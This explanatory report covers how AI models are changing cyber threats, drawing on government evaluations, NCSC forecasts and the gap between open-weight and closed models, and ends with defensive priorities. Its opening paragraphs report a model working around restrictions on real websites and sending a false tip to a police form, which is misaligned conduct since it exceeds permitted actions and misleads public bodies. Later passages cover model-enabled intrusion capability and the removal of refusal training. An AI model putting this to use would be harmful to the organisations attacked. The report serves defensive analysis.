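On 9 October, Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had acted on real websites in unintended ways, during tests and in the company's everyday work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

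These cases are better evidence of what models will do without direction than of how well they can hack. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Filling in a public form takes no security skill, and the tip was marked as spam. But no person decided to send it, and a much more capable model with the same tendency could do more harm.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the false tip from July took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable". A company that owns the model and keeps records of its actions can review them afterwards, but in this case the review came too late for anyone to step in.

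## What does this change about the threats an organisation should expect?

No organisation can prepare for every attack, so its security staff plan against a threat baseline, which is the skill, speed and resources they assume an attacker will have. A bank may assume that a foreign intelligence service will spend months trying to get in. A chain of dental clinics has usually assumed that a criminal will try some known weaknesses with bought software and then move on. An expert could always have broken into the clinics, but they were fairly safe because experts were few and had more profitable targets.

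Attackers could buy some of this expertise before models supplied much of it. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) describes a growing open market in spyware and remote-access software that companies developed for governments and businesses. Models speed up this change and weaken three assumptions that many organisations have made, often without writing them down.

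### Few attackers have the skill

This assumption is no longer safe for weakly defended networks. RAND's agent completed entire attack chains for under $20 in total. Far more people can install such an agent and point it at a target than can carry out the attack themselves.

The assumption has held up better for well-protected systems. GPT-6 Astra failed all seven of Irregular's Elite challenges, and the attacks the NCSC described in November used no new weaknesses. But models went from failing The Last Ones to solving Zero Energy in less than a year, and a company may keep a system for ten years.

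Hacking is also only part of a criminal's work. A gang that breaks into a company still has to negotiate a ransom, launder the money and avoid arrest. A model that is good at finding flaws may not help much with these tasks, so the number of attacks could rise more slowly than the number of people able to carry one out.

### Unusual systems cost too much to study

Many organisations run software that few outsiders know, such as a hospital's old booking system. An attacker might need weeks to understand it and could use the knowledge against only a handful of other victims. Most attackers therefore haven't found it worth the effort, even though the software may be full of flaws.

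Models greatly reduce the effort this kind of study takes. By late 2025, they could solve many of Irregular's hard tasks, which included working out undocumented protocols, and on Zero Energy they designed their own experiments on hardened services. Unusual software also tends to contain common parts. NCSC New Zealand thinks people will probably use AI extensively to find flaws in open-source software, because anyone can read the code. It recommends that organisations list the open-source components they depend on, so that they can tell when a flaw affects them.

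There is less evidence outside tests that obscurity has stopped working. A real attacker may have no copy of the booking system to practise on, and each failed attempt on the live system could raise an alarm. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that if both sides have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still make a difference, such as niche skills, operations that affect physical equipment, and insiders. An organisation with unusual machinery may therefore keep some of its protection for longer, although Claude Mythos Preview eventually completed AISI's industrial range.

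### There is time to patch

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study what changed to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who hasn't installed the update. Organisations have relied on this taking a while. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol took five hours to produce an exploit, which suggests that this time could shrink to hours.

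Many organisations take far longer to install a fix than a model takes to write an exploit, and some of their systems can't be fixed at all. In March 2024, British government departments had no fully funded plan to repair 120 of their 228 legacy systems, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. Departments may have made progress since, but replacing an old system usually takes years. A department still running one was already exposed, so it makes little difference that a model can write an exploit in hours, but more people could now take advantage of the system's weaknesses.

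A quick exploit in a test doesn't always lead to widespread attacks. The PHP flaws of October are some evidence of this, since nobody had reported mass exploitation five days after the fixes.

### One skilled person with many agents

Attackers can benefit from AI agents that still need human guidance. Anthropic estimated that people did 10% to 20% of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign. If each target takes the same total effort as before, an operator who does that share can attack five to ten times as many targets in the same number of hours.

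The cost of an attack also determines which organisations are worth attacking. Suppose an expert's time is worth $100 an hour and a network takes 20 hours to break into, which is AISI's estimate for The Last Ones. The attack costs $2,000, so a criminal who expects to make less than that will choose another victim. If an agent costs $100 to run and leaves the expert two hours of work, the attack costs $300, and every organisation worth between $300 and $2,000 to a criminal becomes a sensible target. The prices are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. Because small organisations far outnumber large ones, cheaper attacks could add many targets.

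The dental clinics now have to consider an attacker who knows what to do when the usual techniques fail, because that attacker may need to spend only a few minutes on each clinic. This matters more to them than whether an agent can work entirely alone.

Attacking many victims with one model has a drawback for the criminal, though. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, testers who used the same model tended to get in by the same route. If real attacks are also alike, a warning from one victim could help many others.

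### What has happened and what the NCSC expects

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since published an assessment of the threat to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, and its 2026 annual review. The NCSC's forecasts are considerably more alarming than anything yet observed.

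| | Observed by early December 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Large suppliers fix hundreds in a single update | A "patch wave" that clears decades of neglected repairs |
| Number of attacks | A marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September | A "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months |
| State hackers | Anthropic caught a group it links to China using Claude | China and Russia will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 |
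| Ransomware | No confirmed case of the kind forecast | AI-powered malware "highly likely" in an attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028 |

In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" normally means a probability of about 80% to 90%. The warning of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents comes from a speech by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne. It is much vaguer, so it would be hard to show afterwards that it was wrong.

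Software flaws are the best-documented part of the change. Horne said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. That project labels bugs as vulnerabilities very readily, so the number overstates the danger. SemiAnalysis also found no clear change in five widely used products some months after Project Glasswing was announced. But large numbers of fixes have arrived, as the NCSC told organisations to expect in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*.

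Attacks have been slower to increase. In September, officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the fixes, and they still had not when Horne launched the annual review on 3 November. The marked rise the NCSC later reported doesn't necessarily contradict this, because attackers can switch to AI agents without the total number of break-ins growing as fast as fixes.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC thinks AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. Horne blamed the coming rise on old vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long, and said AI had not created new ways to attack.

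AISI's results on Zero Energy led the NCSC to issue a stronger warning. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December, Peter Haigh wrote for the agency that progress in AI had changed the risk calculation for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. Networks that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic controls, or the fuller Cyber Assessment Framework are the most exposed.

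The agency gave no figure for that proportion, and nobody has tested the models on a sample of real companies. The agency also cautioned that Zero Energy doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and it expected that companies could detect such attacks. Its firmest conclusion is that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

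The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how long an ability stays under some control. In July, AISI estimated this lag by looking for the earlier closed model that each new open-weight model matched.

On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from these two results. Open-weight models may be further behind on whole attacks than on single tasks, though AISI has few ranges and treats range results as weaker evidence.

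At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that the best models can handle grows by a factor of about 1.8 in 4 months (2^(4/4.7)) and about 2.8 in 7 months. Open-weight models, which lag the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, should therefore manage tasks between about a third and just over half as long.

Some skills may take longer to spread. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on ExploitBench (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

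AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't show whether open-weight models would reproduce the sudden improvement of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December, one had come close enough that this uncertainty offered less reassurance. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI reports that the two models performed equally well on three new ranges. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in October and published its parameters in November, four and five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June.

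One of the ranges, Doing Life, imitates a small company that has followed basic security guidance. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every machine runs antivirus software and that AISI disabled weaker login methods. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 fell just short. Neither model broke into Zero Energy.

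"Comparable" is a loose description with so few attempts, because a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Even a 7% rate would be a concern, since an attacker can try more than once. A successful attack cost about $42. If failures cost the same, an attacker with a 30% success rate would spend about $140 per success, which is less than GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on a much harder network.

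Doing Life had no human defenders, and its basic protections alone stopped most attempts. Even so, an organisation that has followed the guidance but has nobody monitoring its systems should not feel very secure.

The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the closed models of December 2026 at some point in 2027. The dates are similar if we apply AISI's figure for the lag between closed and open-weight models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and early April, and one for GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. These dates assume that open-weight developers keep publishing their best models, which a company or a government could stop.

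### What safeguards and restricted access can delay

The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. These controls work to some extent. OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 from producing any exploits in ExploitGym, and Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 and cut it off because the group was using Anthropic's service.

None of this is possible once a developer has published a model's parameters, because copies run on machines the developer doesn't control. AISI notes that users can also often remove a model's training to refuse. They would have little need to do this with the Kimi models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks.

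Investigators also lose a source of evidence when a group runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 from its own records, but no developer would have such records of that group's activity. The public may therefore learn less about attacks as more groups switch to open-weight models.

Restricting access to one model delays attackers only until another developer produces something similar. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Within a month of the model's announcement in April, AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly as capable. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, however, so attackers did not get unrestricted use of its capabilities.

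Governments face the same problem. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Five months later, people anywhere could download a Chinese model that performed about as well on AISI's new cyber ranges as the June version of Mythos.

A delay of a few months is still useful to organisations that can act in that time. A software maker can fix hundreds of flaws in five months, and a company can take neglected machines off the internet. Replacing a legacy system takes much longer, so the delay is of little use to organisations that depend on one.

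Restrictions can also hinder defenders. On 8 December, Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. That includes researchers who look for weak encryption in order to replace it.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

NCSC officials have argued both sides. In its annual review, the agency predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the environment. They can add monitoring, change the layout and decide what counts as normal behaviour, whereas an intruder has to discover all this while trying not to be noticed.

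Defenders can use the same models, often before attackers can. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by AISI and the NCSC, describes using them to harden systems and improve threat detection. The British government planned a four-week trial, Project DROMOS, and then extended it to live networks. According to Martin, it found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. Some of these may not be real, since models also report false findings, and the real ones still have to be fixed.

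Martin reported in September that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks attackers currently have the advantage. Chismon argues that an attacker's program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, which suits automation well. Defenders often get no such signal, because a quiet day may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed exploit is usually a minor setback for an attacker, but a bad update can cut off a company's remote access, the sort of disruption the defender was trying to prevent. Defenders therefore need someone to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

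The two views are compatible if defenders have the better position but can't yet use it fully. The annual review itself warns that the advantage "is not a given". Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that would begin by detecting and blocking attacks. The network is still only planned, and Chismon cautioned that organisations can't yet rely on agents to defend them.

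How much an organisation gains or loses from AI models depends heavily on how fast it installs fixes. Imagine that attackers used to need five days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, and that a company took 14 days to install the fix, so it was exposed for nine days. Models then cut the attackers' time to five hours. If the company also speeds up and installs fixes in two days, its exposure falls from nine days to less than two. If it still takes 14 days, its exposure rises to almost 14.

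When software makers fix flaws faster, this difference widens. Each published fix protects those who install it but also gives attackers something to study, so more frequent fixes help organisations that install them quickly and can harm those that don't. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC predicted a similar "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't.

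So far, attackers have mostly used weaknesses that organisations already knew how to fix. The NCSC found that even state-linked hackers often relied on flaws that already had a patch. Basic controls would have prevented many of these break-ins. They may not prevent as many once attackers have models that can get through a hardened network on their own, but an organisation that hasn't applied them is already at risk from much weaker models.

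### The NCSC's priorities

The NCSC's advice of 1 December, as KBY Technologies reports it, begins with the machines that an organisation exposes to the internet. Anything that doesn't need to be reachable from outside should come offline, and many other systems can move behind a login service or a corporate VPN, a private connection for staff. For whatever remains, the agency asks four questions:

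- Do you know what you have exposed?
- Are you maintaining it at the necessary pace?
- Can you detect suspicious activity on it?
- Can you isolate it and recover it?

Urgent fixes now need to be installed "within hours (rather than days)". This demanding standard conflicts to some extent with Chismon's warning that a hasty update can break things. Reducing exposure first makes the conflict easier to manage, because a company with five exposed systems can test and install urgent fixes much faster than one with five hundred. It also helps against flaws that have no fix yet, since an attacker on the internet can't directly reach a machine that isn't exposed to it.

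If an organisation can't scan, patch or monitor an old system that faces the internet, the NCSC advises replacing or removing it and, until then, assuming that someone may already have broken in. This could mean keeping sensitive data off the system and limiting which other machines it can contact.

The third priority is protecting the rest of the network. The NCSC recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device, and a second login check wherever passkeys aren't possible. Administrators and remote staff should get these protections first. These measures would have made the stolen login details that appear in so many of these attacks much less useful.

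Organisations should also keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack. The NCSC expects AI-driven intrusions to be detectable, but an overnight alert is only useful if someone is on duty to act on it.

Defenders can use AI for some of this work now. Chismon suggests starting with tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as summarising reports of new threats for a human analyst. For anything riskier, the NCSC's framework has five criteria: how far an action reaches, how much it affects, how critical the system is, how predictable the outcome is and whether someone can undo it. Blocking one suspicious address for an hour does well on all five, unlike letting an agent rewrite a hospital's firewall rules.
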